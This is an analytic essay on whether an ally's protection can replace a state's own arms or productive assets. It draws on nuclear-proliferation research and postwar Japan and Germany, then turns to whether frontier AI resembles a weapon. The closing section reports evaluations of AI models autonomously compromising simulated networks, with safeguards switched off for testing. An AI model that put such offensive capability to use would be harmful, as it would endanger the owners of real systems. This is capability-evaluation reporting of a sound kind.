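The statistical studies conflict. According to Narang's review, Singh and Way (2004) and Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but not detectably less likely to pursue them. Fuhrmann found that protected states were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon, as did Müller and Schmidt. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence that nuclear policies had much effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

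Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) was the first statistical study to focus on security guarantees. They combined data on many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduce the chance that a state will explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

Reiter was less encouraging in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). He found strong evidence that a state is less inclined to build nuclear weapons if an ally stations its own on the state's soil. He found very limited evidence that alliances alone have this effect, and no evidence that foreign troops do. If he is right, a treaty is a much weaker substitute for a state's own nuclear weapons than an ally's weapons stationed on its soil.

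Narang offers one way to reconcile these results. Protected states are somewhat less likely on average to seek nuclear weapons, but some guarantees reassured an ally and others failed badly. Among the 64 protected states, those with the most integrated military arrangements were 19.7% less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year than those with none. The reduction was 12.6% for treaties with specific conditions and 11.7% for treaties with economic provisions, though the evidence on conditions was weak. All three are reductions in a probability that was already very low.

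There are so few cases that a disagreement about one or two countries can matter a great deal. Narang opens by asking why Britain and France built the bomb despite American protection, while Japan, Taiwan and South Korea did not pursue it. But Lanoszka writes that South Korea and Taiwan did have suspect nuclear programmes, and that the United States had to put pressure on both in the 1970s.

### Preventing a programme and stopping one

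A guarantor and its ally can see the same guarantee very differently. In mid-1977, President Jimmy Carter was planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. According to Lanoszka, a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that the United States could ease fears of a South Korean bomb by giving the country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this was nonsense, because South Korea already had a treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory.

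Lanoszka argues that allies judge a nuclear guarantee largely by the conventional troops that come with it, which can fight as well as serve as a tripwire. An ally that expects a large withdrawal starts to doubt the whole guarantee and may begin to prepare a nuclear option. Reiter found no effect for troops, but both could be right if what alarms an ally is losing troops it had relied on. A comparison of states with and without foreign troops could miss that.

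Lanoszka's main conclusion is that alliances are better at preventing nuclear programmes than at ending them. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States appeared to have shut down South Korea's programme and pushed it into ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. But the scare under Carter came afterwards, and South Korea kept violating inspection rules into the early 1980s. Lanoszka also thinks South Korea was unusually easy to pressure because of the state of its programme, so the same pressure may not work everywhere.

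Gene Gerzhoy considers alliances more effective at preventing proliferation, arguing in a 2015 article that the United States thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions by threatening to abandon it. Lanoszka objects that if fear of abandonment makes states want the bomb, such threats should make them want it more.

I think the answer to this objection lies in whether the threat is conditional.

A state has more reason to build nuclear weapons if it doubts its ally will protect it even without them, but if the ally threatens to leave only if the state builds a bomb, the state can keep its protection by not building one. The threat is stronger because a new arsenal takes years to become a reliable deterrent. Dalton (2026) notes in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that a new nuclear state would remain vulnerable for years, probably until it had 100 or more weapons that could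 survive an attack. West Germany could therefore have lost American protection long before its own weapons were ready.

Lanoszka believes that a guarantor's best leverage is economic and technological, because an ally that depends on its trade or technology may drop a nuclear programme to protect its own welfare. Where that happened, the ally gave up the programme partly for economic reasons, so its restraint is weaker evidence that a guarantor's weapons can replace a state's own.

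Monteiro and Debs (2014) make a stronger claim for guarantees in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee come to see the bomb as essential. But it is hard to know in advance which guarantees are ironclad. If the only evidence that a guarantee fell short is that the ally built a bomb, no case could disprove the claim.

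Britain and France are the obvious test cases, since both acquired nuclear weapons while in NATO. Narang attributes this to doubts that the United States would risk New York to save London or Paris. These doubts grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, showing that its missiles could reach American cities. They explain France's bomb, first tested in 1960, better than Britain's. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed, and tested one in 1952. So Britain is better evidence that a guarantee may not stop a programme already under way, as Lanoszka would expect.

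### Guarantees that backfire

The allies discussed so far wanted the bomb because they doubted their guarantor. Sukin argues in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that an ally can also want it because the guarantor seems too willing to fight. A nuclear war over Europe would do most of its damage there, so Europeans may be more cautious than Americans. An ally with its own weapons has more influence over the guarantor and depends on it less. In the 1950s, British leaders worried that American impatience could start a world war, and hoped that a thermonuclear bomb would give them more say in Washington.

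Sukin tested the idea on 1,233 people in Britain in the spring of 2021. Respondents imagined a Russian attack on a NATO member. Sukin varied whether Russia used nuclear weapons, whether the American response would be nuclear or conventional, and whether British officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. Approval of further investment in Britain's own nuclear weapons was 36% when a nuclear response was likely, 33% when it was unlikely and 30% when the likely response was conventional.

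These differences are small, and the underlying effect was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of Sukin's three models of nuclear investment. Britain also has nuclear weapons already, and supporting more spending on an existing arsenal is a much smaller step than supporting a first bomb. The experiment is more useful as evidence against simple substitution, because a credible American guarantee did not make people want fewer British weapons, nuclear or conventional.

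Reiter also warns that a threatened state may refuse foreign nuclear weapons on its soil for fear of entrapment. The guarantor would then be unable to offer the one commitment for which Reiter found strong evidence.

### What the nuclear bargain left out

States that gave up nuclear weapons could still use nuclear technology. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, protects their right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to exchange equipment, materials and information for those purposes.

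*Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes how the United States combined extended deterrence with help for civil nuclear programmes to keep West Germany, Japan and Sweden from building nuclear weapons. An ally's missiles could take the place of Japanese nuclear weapons but not of Japanese power stations, which nobody asked Japan to give up.

Civilian and military uses are hard to separate at two stages of the fuel cycle. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use around 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which can then go into new fuel or into a bomb. Both kinds of plant are legitimate industrial facilities, but a state that has either one has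 already done much of the hardest work of building a weapon.

Most states with nuclear power have neither, which may be partly why the civil exception has been less dangerous than it sounds. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) reports that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and attributes this to the political obstacles such programmes create.

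Allies fought hard to keep enrichment and reprocessing. Lanoszka notes that the Ford administration did not press Japan as hard as it could have for clear non-proliferation pledges, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. The Carter administration objected in 1977 when Japan was ready to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai, but Japan was able to start the plant after months of negotiation. In a 1988 agreement, the United States gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess. Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

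South Korea got much less than Japan. Under American pressure, it cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and Lanoszka wrote in 2018 that South Korea's agreements with the United States still ruled out reprocessing. It could build a large fleet of power reactors, which now supply about 30% of its electricity, but it had to rely on other countries for enriched fuel and find somewhere to store the spent fuel. South Korean governments have long complained that they lack Japan's right to reprocess.

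That has begun to change. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines. By June 2026, according to Chevreuil, American experts often cited South Korea as an example of nuclear latency, which means using civil or dual-use technology to come within months of a working weapon without building one.

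### Rearmament as trust in America fell

If protection replaces arms, allies should rearm when they lose confidence in it. Events in 2025 and 2026 came close to testing this. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) lists what shook allied confidence. The United States ended its aid to Ukraine in 2025 and imposed tariffs on allies. In 2026 it announced that it intended to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. It also went to war with Iran without notifying its allies, and threatened to leave NATO when they did not send their navies to help. The formal US promise of nuclear protection stayed in place. In the terms of the earlier example, *r* fell while *g* changed much less.

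Allied military spending rose sharply. Only three NATO members met the target of 2% of GDP in 2014, but NATO expected every member to meet it in 2025. At The Hague in June 2025, members set a new target of 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and the rest for related spending such as infrastructure.

Distrust is only one possible cause of higher allied spending. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a state facing a greater threat should arm more even if it trusts its ally completely. The United States was also demanding that its allies spend more. Defense Priorities' *Achieving burden sharing retrenchment vs conditionality* (2025) recommends both withdrawal and conditional threats of withdrawal to raise allied spending, and accepts that some allies may want nuclear weapons as a result. An ally that spends more to satisfy Washington is trying to keep the American guarantee rather than replace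 it.

The weapons allies are buying help to distinguish between these explanations. Van Hooft reports a rapid build-up of long-range precision weapons in Europe and Asia, and regards it as the most concrete result of doubts about American nuclear protection. These weapons would let allies strike deep into an attacker's territory without waiting for the United States. A state that only wanted to reach a spending target could have chosen something easier.

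European governments have also looked for another guarantor. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a French policy of "forward deterrence", which includes a larger nuclear arsenal and joint exercises with several allies. France, Britain and Germany are coordinating on deterrence in pairs. France's partners would still be relying on an ally, but one that is closer and, for now, easier to trust. Because France has far fewer warheads than the United States, they would be accepting a smaller *g* in the hope of a higher *r*.

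Some allies are debating whether to acquire their own nuclear weapons. Dalton finds at least some public discussion of this in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Sweden, and also in Ukraine, which has no American guarantee. Attitudes in the United States have softened. Chevreuil interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington might tolerate or even help an ally's nuclear programme. Half said views in their circles were negative, but 19 called them positive, mixed or improving.

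Dalton expects that an ally that moved from debating nuclear weapons to building them would face years of sabotage, sanctions and domestic opposition before it had a usable arsenal. China has already done serious damage to the South Korean and Japanese economies over lesser disputes. American law would also require sanctions on the ally, so it might lose American protection when it most needed it.

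For these reasons, van Hooft expects few states to rush to build nuclear weapons and more to hedge by making technical preparations. How well they can prepare depends on what they kept when they renounced nuclear weapons. Japan has stocks of plutonium and decades of experience with enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea has advanced missiles and a large reactor industry, but it would still have to build the plants that make bomb fuel.

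## What protection can replace and what it cannot

American protection could substitute for Japanese nuclear weapons but not for Japanese power stations. In 1972 two American economists drew a general version of this distinction while trying to improve the national accounts.

### Goods that people buy only for what they prevent

In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) asked whether gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, measures how well off its people are. They rebuilt the American national accounts around household consumption and removed spending that gives nobody direct satisfaction. They called one group of these items "regrettables", with defence as the main example.

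Nordhaus and Tobin had another reason for leaving defence out. The accounts record what defence costs, which is a poor guide to how safe it makes anyone. American defence spending rose about a hundredfold between 1929 and 1965, but they thought it obvious that Americans had not become a hundred times safer. The same safety cost far more because international relations had deteriorated and military technology had changed. Any cheaper way of getting that safety is therefore a gain. They wrote that a disarmament agreement that raised consumption by 10% would be worth as much as new industrial processes that did the same. A good ally can also raise consumption by reducing what a state has to spend to be safe.

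Sorting actual budgets this way took some judgement. Nordhaus and Tobin counted education, health and transport as investment, because they raise productivity or serve households directly. They counted half of atomic energy, which the official accounts listed under defence, as investment and the other half as regrettable, along with all of space research. The choice on space looks worse now, because farmers, airlines and weather forecasters depend on satellites. An asset can stop being a regrettable when people find other uses for it.

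### Three questions about an asset

Whether an ally's protection can fully replace an asset depends on whether the asset provides anything besides security, whether an ally can provide that security from outside, and whether the owner could rebuild the asset if the ally failed.

Tanks provide only security, which an ally could provide instead. A steelworks also provides steel, wages, profits and taxes, and a state that closed its steelworks in return for protection would lose all of these even if its ally kept its promise.

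Some assets, such as police forces, provide only security but are still hard for an ally to replace. Nordhaus and Tobin treat police much like armies, as something people pay for only because of what might happen without them. But to deter burglary, a foreign government would have to put its own officers on the streets, and few states would want that. Deterring invasion is unusual because a distant country can do much of it by making a threat.

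Being able to rebuild a capability matters because alliances end. A state that scraps its tanks but keeps its engineers and factories can have tanks again in a few years. But skills disappear faster than people expect. After the Vanguard class, Britain went years without designing a nuclear submarine, and many of its specialists left. The next class ran years late, and the builder had to bring in engineers from the American company Electric Boat.

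| Asset | Is security all it yields? | Can an ally supply that security? | Can the owner rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Yes | Mostly, once help arrives | In a few years, if the factories remain |
| Nuclear warheads | Nearly, though they also bring influence | Yes, if rivals believe the threat | In years, and sooner with civil fuel plants |
| Police | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes, by recruiting |
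| Steelworks | No | Partly, by sending weapons | Slowly, and at great expense |

A "no" has different consequences in each column. If the asset also earns income, the guarantor could in principle pay the owner for the loss. If an ally can't supply the security, payment would leave the state richer but still exposed. If the owner can't rebuild, the bargain may still be good, but only with an ally the state trusts for a very long time.

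### Wealth as a source of security

The comparison includes a steelworks because a country that makes steel can make guns. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls this latent power, the wealth and population from which a state can build armed forces, as distinct from military power, the forces it already has. States watch each other's latent power because a rich neighbour with a small army could have a big one in a decade.

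Russia's defeat in the First World War shows how much latent power matters. Between 1914 and 1917, Russia made 3.3 million rifles to Germany's 8.5 million, and 28,000 machine guns to Germany's 280,000. In 1915, some Russian soldiers had to wait for others to fall before they got a rifle. Germany forced Russia out of the war with about a third of the German forces, while the rest fought Britain and France.

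No one could have predicted this from GNP. Between 1815 and 1914 Russia's GNP was close to Britain's, because Russia had so many peasants. But the peasants ate much of what they grew, which left the government little to spend on an army. Mearsheimer therefore measures latent power up to 1960 by iron and steel production and energy consumption, weighted equally, and uses GNP only for later years.

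Michael Beckley proposed a more general correction in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argues that power depends on net resources, which are what a country has left after feeding its people, keeping order at home and running its economy. No one publishes figures for net resources, so he approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If two countries have equal GDP, the one with ten times the population scores a tenth as much. This helps explain how Britain defeated China in the nineteenth century, when China had the larger economy.

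Beckley's formula is rough. On 2023 figures, it gives Ireland about a hundred times the score of Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies. The profits of foreign companies inflate Ireland's GDP, but the gap would be very large even without them. The score is best read as an estimate of how much military power a country could afford, and Ireland has chosen to spend very little on its military.

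That choice is common. Britain had nearly 70% of the industrial strength of Europe's great powers between 1840 and 1860 but never built an army to match. States also differ in how efficiently they turn economic strength into weapons. By 1942, after overrunning the western Soviet Union, Germany had more than three times the Soviet Union's economic strength on Mearsheimer's measure, but it built 9,200 tanks that year while the Soviet Union built 24,446.

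Latent power, such as industry, takes years to turn into weapons, so it is little use against a surprise attack. An ally can also share some of its own latent power. Before 1914, for example, France helped pay for Russian railways so that Russia could get troops to the German border faster. An alliance can therefore give a state without much industry a good part of the security that industry would have provided. It cannot supply the rest of what industry yields, which is income.

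Governments have sometimes limited their spending on arms to protect this income. In the 1930s British policymakers feared that rapid rearmament would wreck the economy, which they called the "fourth arm of defence". They may have held back too long, but they were right that a state with a ruined economy can't keep its armed forces supplied during a war.

### Why guarantors usually want rich allies

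A guarantor may prefer its ally to be militarily weak, so that the ally can't leave. Mearsheimer writes that the United States did not let West Germany or Japan build the forces they would have needed to become great powers again. But it wanted both countries to be rich.

Joanne Gowa explained this preference in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both partners richer, and each can spend some of the extra income on its armed forces or move workers and machines into making weapons. Trade can therefore strengthen a rival's military or add to the strength of an alliance, effects Gowa called security externalities. In a 1993 article, Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that allies traded more with each other than other countries did, especially when two great powers dominated the world.

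During the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its wealth on defence than the United States did. Mearsheimer attributes this partly to America having rich allies, including West Germany and Japan, while the Soviet Union's allies were poor. If the United States had kept West Germany and Japan poor, it would have had to spend more on defence itself.

Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade?*, model trade between two countries that might fight in the future. Each divides its income among current consumption, saving for future production, and arms. Trade makes both richer, but the smaller country gains more in proportion to its size and puts a larger share of the gain into arms. If the gap in size is wide enough, the larger country does better by refusing to trade.

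Japan imported 90% of the petroleum it used between 1937 and 1940. Two-thirds of those imports came from the United States, which gradually cut off trade to restrain Japan. Twenty years later the two countries were allies, and the US government was resisting American manufacturers who wanted protection from Japanese goods. Japan still depended heavily on American trade, but its growth had become useful to the United States.

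States don't always follow this logic. As Garfinkel and colleagues also describe, Britain kept trading with Germany until 1914 while preparing for a possible war with it, because the British government thought the gains were too large to give up. Guarantors can also act against an ally's success. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that set minimum prices for its computer chips and opened its market to foreign ones, and in 1987 it imposed tariffs when it judged that Japan had not complied. This was a serious dispute about a strategic industry, but the United States was asking for higher prices and a share of the market, and Japanese companies went on making chips.

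There is also a reason for productive states to want protection more than others do. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, describes two countries that each divide their resources between guns and butter, where butter stands for everything people consume. They then split all the butter by force or by bargaining under the threat of force. In a simple version, a country's share is its guns divided by the total number of guns. Its best choice depends on how much butter it must give up to make a gun, and the ratio of guns works out as

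G₁ / G₂ = √(β₂ / β₁)

where β is each country's productivity in making butter.

Suppose two countries each have 1 unit of resources, enough to make 1 unit of butter. Each spends half its resources on guns and ends up with 0.5 units of butter. Now let the first country become twice as productive at making butter. It must now give up twice as much butter for each gun, so it cuts its guns to 0.44 units, while its rival makes 0.62. Total butter rises from 1 to 1.5, but with fewer guns the first country gets only 41% of it, or about 0.62. About three-quarters of the increase goes to the rival.

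If an ally made the first country's output completely safe, the country could put everything into butter. Its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 at the lower productivity, a gain of 0.5, and from 0.62 to 2 at the higher productivity, a gain of 1.38. In this model, protection is therefore worth almost three times as much to the country once it becomes more productive, and a guarantor that asked it to become less productive in return would destroy most of the guarantee's value. Skaperdas warns that higher productivity does not always make a country weaker. When governments are risk-averse, for example, a country with more resources tends to be more powerful. Even where the link between productivity and weakness fails, a country with more to lose gains more from protection.

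### Japan: light arms and heavy industry

Postwar Japan is the standard example of a state that used protection to become rich. Sugiyama (2016), following the historian Masataka Kosaka, defines the Yoshida Doctrine as a plan for Japan to use the resources it saved on defence to become a trading nation. Its economy grew by an average of more than 9% a year between 1959 and 1970.

Besides providing soldiers, the United States supported loans to Japanese industry, lowered tariffs and bought more than 30% of Japan's exports during the 1960s. According to the National Academies' *Background*, Japanese companies signed more than 40,000 contracts between 1951 and 1984 to acquire foreign technology, including Du Pont's patents for nylon and RCA's for colour television.

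Hugh Patrick and Henry Rosovsky estimated in 1976 that Japan's economy would by then have been 30% smaller if it had paid the full cost of its own defence. An effect that large is possible only if Japan invested nearly all the savings well. If a country saves 5% of GDP on defence, invests it all and earns a return of 30% a year, its economy grows 1.5 percentage points faster and after twenty years is about 35% larger than it would have been. If households consume half the savings, the difference shrinks to about 16%.

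Hoshiro (2022), in *Deconstructing the ‘Yoshida Doctrine’*, doubts the whole account. Researchers coined the term in the late 1970s, more than twenty years after Yoshida left office, and used it in the 1980s to defend Japan against the charge of free-riding. Military spending as a share of GDP was higher under Yoshida than under the later governments that supposedly followed his doctrine, and it exceeded 2% only under him and in the first half of his successor's term. About half of that spending supported the American forces in Japan, so in those years the alliance added to Japan's military budget as well as reducing it.

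Yoshida was less opposed to rearmament than he is usually portrayed. In 1951 he secretly agreed to set up a force of 50,000. In 1953 the Americans asked for 345,000 troops and his envoy offered 180,000. Hoshiro takes his statistical analysis of many countries as evidence that neither the alliance nor the American troops explain Japan's light armament. He regards the link between low military spending and fast growth as spurious.

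His result on alliances conflicts with that of DiGiuseppe and Poast, who found that states with democratic allies tend to spend less on defence. But even if the alliance did lower Japan's spending, the country's constitution and public opinion would have limited its forces to some extent anyway. So Japan is weak evidence that protection makes a country rich by reducing its defence budget.

Japan's case is better evidence of what the guarantor wanted in return. The United States asked Japan for bases, diplomatic loyalty and, at times, a larger army. It did not ask Japan to close its shipyards or stop making steel, even though both could serve a war effort and had done so within living memory. Industry also gave Japan the means to rearm if the alliance failed. By 1987 Japan's GNP was larger than the Soviet Union's, and it still relied on American protection.

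### Germany: banning industry, then sharing it

Powerful states did try to take away productive capacity in Germany. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed a plan to cut German industry to roughly half its 1938 level. They limited steel production to 5.8 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what Germany had made before the war. They also planned to stop Germany making synthetic oil, synthetic rubber and aluminium, and to dismantle factories or ship them abroad as reparations. They reasoned that a Germany without heavy industry could not build another Wehrmacht, which is close to the idea of latent power.

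The plan shows what such a ban costs the countries that impose it, but not what a state would accept, because Germans had no say in it. Germany had paid for much of its imported food by selling manufactured goods. With the factories idle, Britain and the United States had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on food and other supplies for their zones. Herbert Hoover, the former American president, toured Germany and reported in March 1947 that it could become a pastoral country only if 25 million people died or left. Germany's neighbours also suffered, because they had relied on its coal and machinery.

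The Western powers relaxed their limits on German steel production in stages. In August 1947 Britain and the United States raised the annual limit for their zones to 10.7 million tonnes. By 1949 the limit for West Germany was 11.1 million tonnes. West German mills exceeded it in 1950 and made about 34 million tonnes in 1960.

The ban's expense and the Cold War both helped end the limits, and their effects are hard to separate. The Cold War had turned West Germany from a defeated enemy into a possible ally whose wealth would strengthen the West. Without the Soviet threat, the limits might have lasted longer, but Hoover's objection would still have applied because someone had to feed the population.

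France had the most to fear from German steel, and had also wanted German coal for its own mills. The International Authority for the Ruhr, which began work in 1949, let France and other countries decide how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germany had to export. Germans resented it as foreign control. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed instead that France and Germany put their coal and steel production under a common authority, open to other countries, so that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

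Six countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. Companies kept their mines, mills and profits. A High Authority, independent of the national governments, could raise a levy on production, monitor investment plans, enforce rules on prices and competition, and set production quotas in a crisis. The same rules applied to French and German firms. The members ended tariffs on coal and steel traded among themselves, and the Ruhr authority closed.

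The Community gave France early warning and some influence, because it would have been hard to divert large amounts of steel into weapons without the High Authority noticing. It did not make war literally impossible, since the German mills were still on German soil and a government preparing for war could have seized them. American troops in Germany probably did more to reassure France. But the Community lasted fifty years, while the ban had begun to give way within eighteen months. West Germany had a reason to stay, because the Community let its steel industry grow.

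In October 1954, as part of the agreements that brought it into NATO, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It had regained its heavy industry a few years earlier, when it faced the same rivals and relied on the same protector.

### What a state would need in return

In the earlier example, a state with an income of 100 needed 8 units of security costing 1 each, and an ally offered rg = 4 of them for an autonomy cost of k = 2. Now suppose the state also has an asset that costs p = 3 a year to run, supplies s = 4 units of security and earns y. The numbers are invented, and real governments would have trouble estimating any of them.

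With the asset and no ally, the state pays for the asset, collects the income and buys the other 4 units of security itself. It ends up with

100 + y − p − (8 − s) = 92 + (y − p + s)

With the ally and no asset, it ends up with 92 + (rg − k), as before.

Suppose the ally will protect the state only if it gives up the asset. The state should agree if the ally also makes a yearly payment T of at least the difference:

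T = (y − p + s) − (rg − k) = y − p + s − rg + k

For a weapon, y is 0 and T is −1, so the state needs no payment to accept the deal and would itself pay up to 1 for it. For a productive asset that earns y = 6, T is 5. The security on both sides of the exchange is the same, and the difference in T comes entirely from the income.

| What the state has | Weapon (y = 0) | Productive asset (y = 6) |
|---|---|---|
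| Neither asset nor ally | 92 | 92 |
| Asset only | 93 | 99 |
| Ally only | 94 | 94 |
| Both | 95 | 101 |

The last row shows why a guarantor that wants the state to disarm has to make its protection conditional on disarmament. Even a well-protected state would rather keep the weapon, because the weapon supplies 4 units of security for 3, a net gain of 1. But the state gives up only that gain by accepting the condition, which is small compared with what the alliance is worth to it.

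In the bottom row, a state that keeps its productive asset gains 2 from the alliance, so it would pay the guarantor up to 2 for protection. If the guarantor insists that the state give up the asset, the guarantor has to pay the state at least 5 instead. Insisting therefore leaves the guarantor 7 worse off and with a poorer ally, so it would insist only if it greatly feared the asset. With the weapon, insisting leaves the guarantor only 1 worse off.

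In practice, protected states have paid their guarantors, which is consistent with the weapon column. Japan pays part of the cost of the American troops it hosts. Hoshiro recounts that in 1981 US Congressman Stephen Neal proposed going further, with a security tax on Japan of 2% of its GNP. There was no comparable proposal for the United States to pay Japan to do without an industry.

Growth makes the productive asset much harder to buy out. If y grows by 10% a year, it reaches 15.6 after ten years, and the payment has to rise from 5 to about 14.6. A fixed payment of 5 would be too small after the first year. The state would need a promise that the payment would keep up with the income it would have earned, which it can only guess at. No court could enforce that promise either.

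The longer rebuilding takes, the higher the price T. Suppose the ally has a 5% chance of leaving each year. If it leaves, the state has 92 a year instead of 99 until it rebuilds the productive asset, a loss of 7 a year. If rebuilding takes one year, the expected loss is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, which raises T from 5 to 5.35. If it takes ten years, the expected loss is 3.5 and T rises to 8.5. For the weapon, ten years of rebuilding adds only 0.5, and the state would still accept the bargain without payment. This assumes it could buy ordinary arms as soon as the ally left. If it couldn't, losing even the weapon would be much more dangerous.

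A state loses less by sharing the asset than by giving it up. If it keeps a half share, with half the income, half the security and half the cost, it gives up 3.5 of the asset's net value of 7, and T falls from 5 to 1.5. The members of the Coal and Steel Community gave up even less, because they kept their own industries and shared only some of the control.

A guarantor that doesn't want to pay could threaten to withdraw its protection instead. The threat works only if the state would lose more by losing the ally than by losing the asset:

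rg − k > s + y − p

For the weapon, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the state gives way. For the productive asset, the left side is still 2 but the right side is 7, so the state gives up the alliance. A more reliable ally would not change this. The state needs only 8 units of security, so even complete protection is worth at most 8 − 2 = 6 to it, which is less than 7.

But a state in greater danger might yield to the threat. If it needs 12 units of security and can count on its ally for 10, the left side is 8, and the threat is enough to make it give up even the productive asset. South Korea was in roughly this position when it cancelled its reprocessing plant in 1976. The guarantor's advantage is small, however. If the asset's income grows by 10% a year, y passes 7 in the second year, and from then on the state does better to keep the asset and lose the ally.

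## The case that frontier AI is like arms

A guarantor can get a state to give up a weapon without paying for it, but might have to pay heavily for a productive asset. The price of the bargain therefore depends on which of the two frontier AI resembles more. The argument that it resembles a weapon has three premises:

1. Frontier AI gives a state decisive military or cyber power.
2. That power is most of what frontier AI is worth to a state.
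3. An ally can use the power on the state's behalf.

If all three are true, a state could rely on an ally for frontier AI much as Japan relies on one for nuclear weapons.

### What frontier models can do in a cyberattack

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In its simpler tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level versions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them 73% of the time.

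A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, adds computers that run industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either range, although only a later version of it finished Cooling Tower.

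Both ranges were easy targets, with flaws for the model to find and nobody defending them. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, which follows many best practices in cyber defence and has no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got in on every completed run.

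| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with the newer model.

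AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, but a government using a model as a weapon would switch them off too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two more important conditions: no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "elite" category.

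Attackers outside the laboratory have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. But it found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Even a very capable hacking model may not give a state decisive power, meaning enough to settle a conflict. Chatham House recalls two cyberattacks from 2017. One hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, and the other, a few weeks later, threw companies and governments into crisis. The damage was serious, but the victims restored their systems and no government gave up territory. Nuclear threats are more frightening partly because a state can't restore a destroyed city the way it can restore a computer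 system. A cyberattack could matter far more at the start of an invasion, when disabling air defences or railways for two days might be decisive.

### Planning, intelligence and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Armed forces also want frontier AI for work other than hacking. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects the largest effects in two areas. Decision-support systems would let commanders analyse far more intelligence and choose between plans faster, and autonomous platforms such as drones would change how forces sense, move and strike. Generative models can also play the enemy in war games and suggest alternative courses of action.

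The United States is well ahead in buying these systems. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has committed roughly $800 million to contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and has agreements with seven AI companies covering classified systems. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that NATO and Five Eyes allies lacked America's resources, experience and scale. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

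It is less clear how much military advantage this money buys. Ukraine has had considerable success with cheap autonomous systems that it improves every few weeks, though it has far less computing power than the United States. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a person facing a feast with their jaw wired shut.

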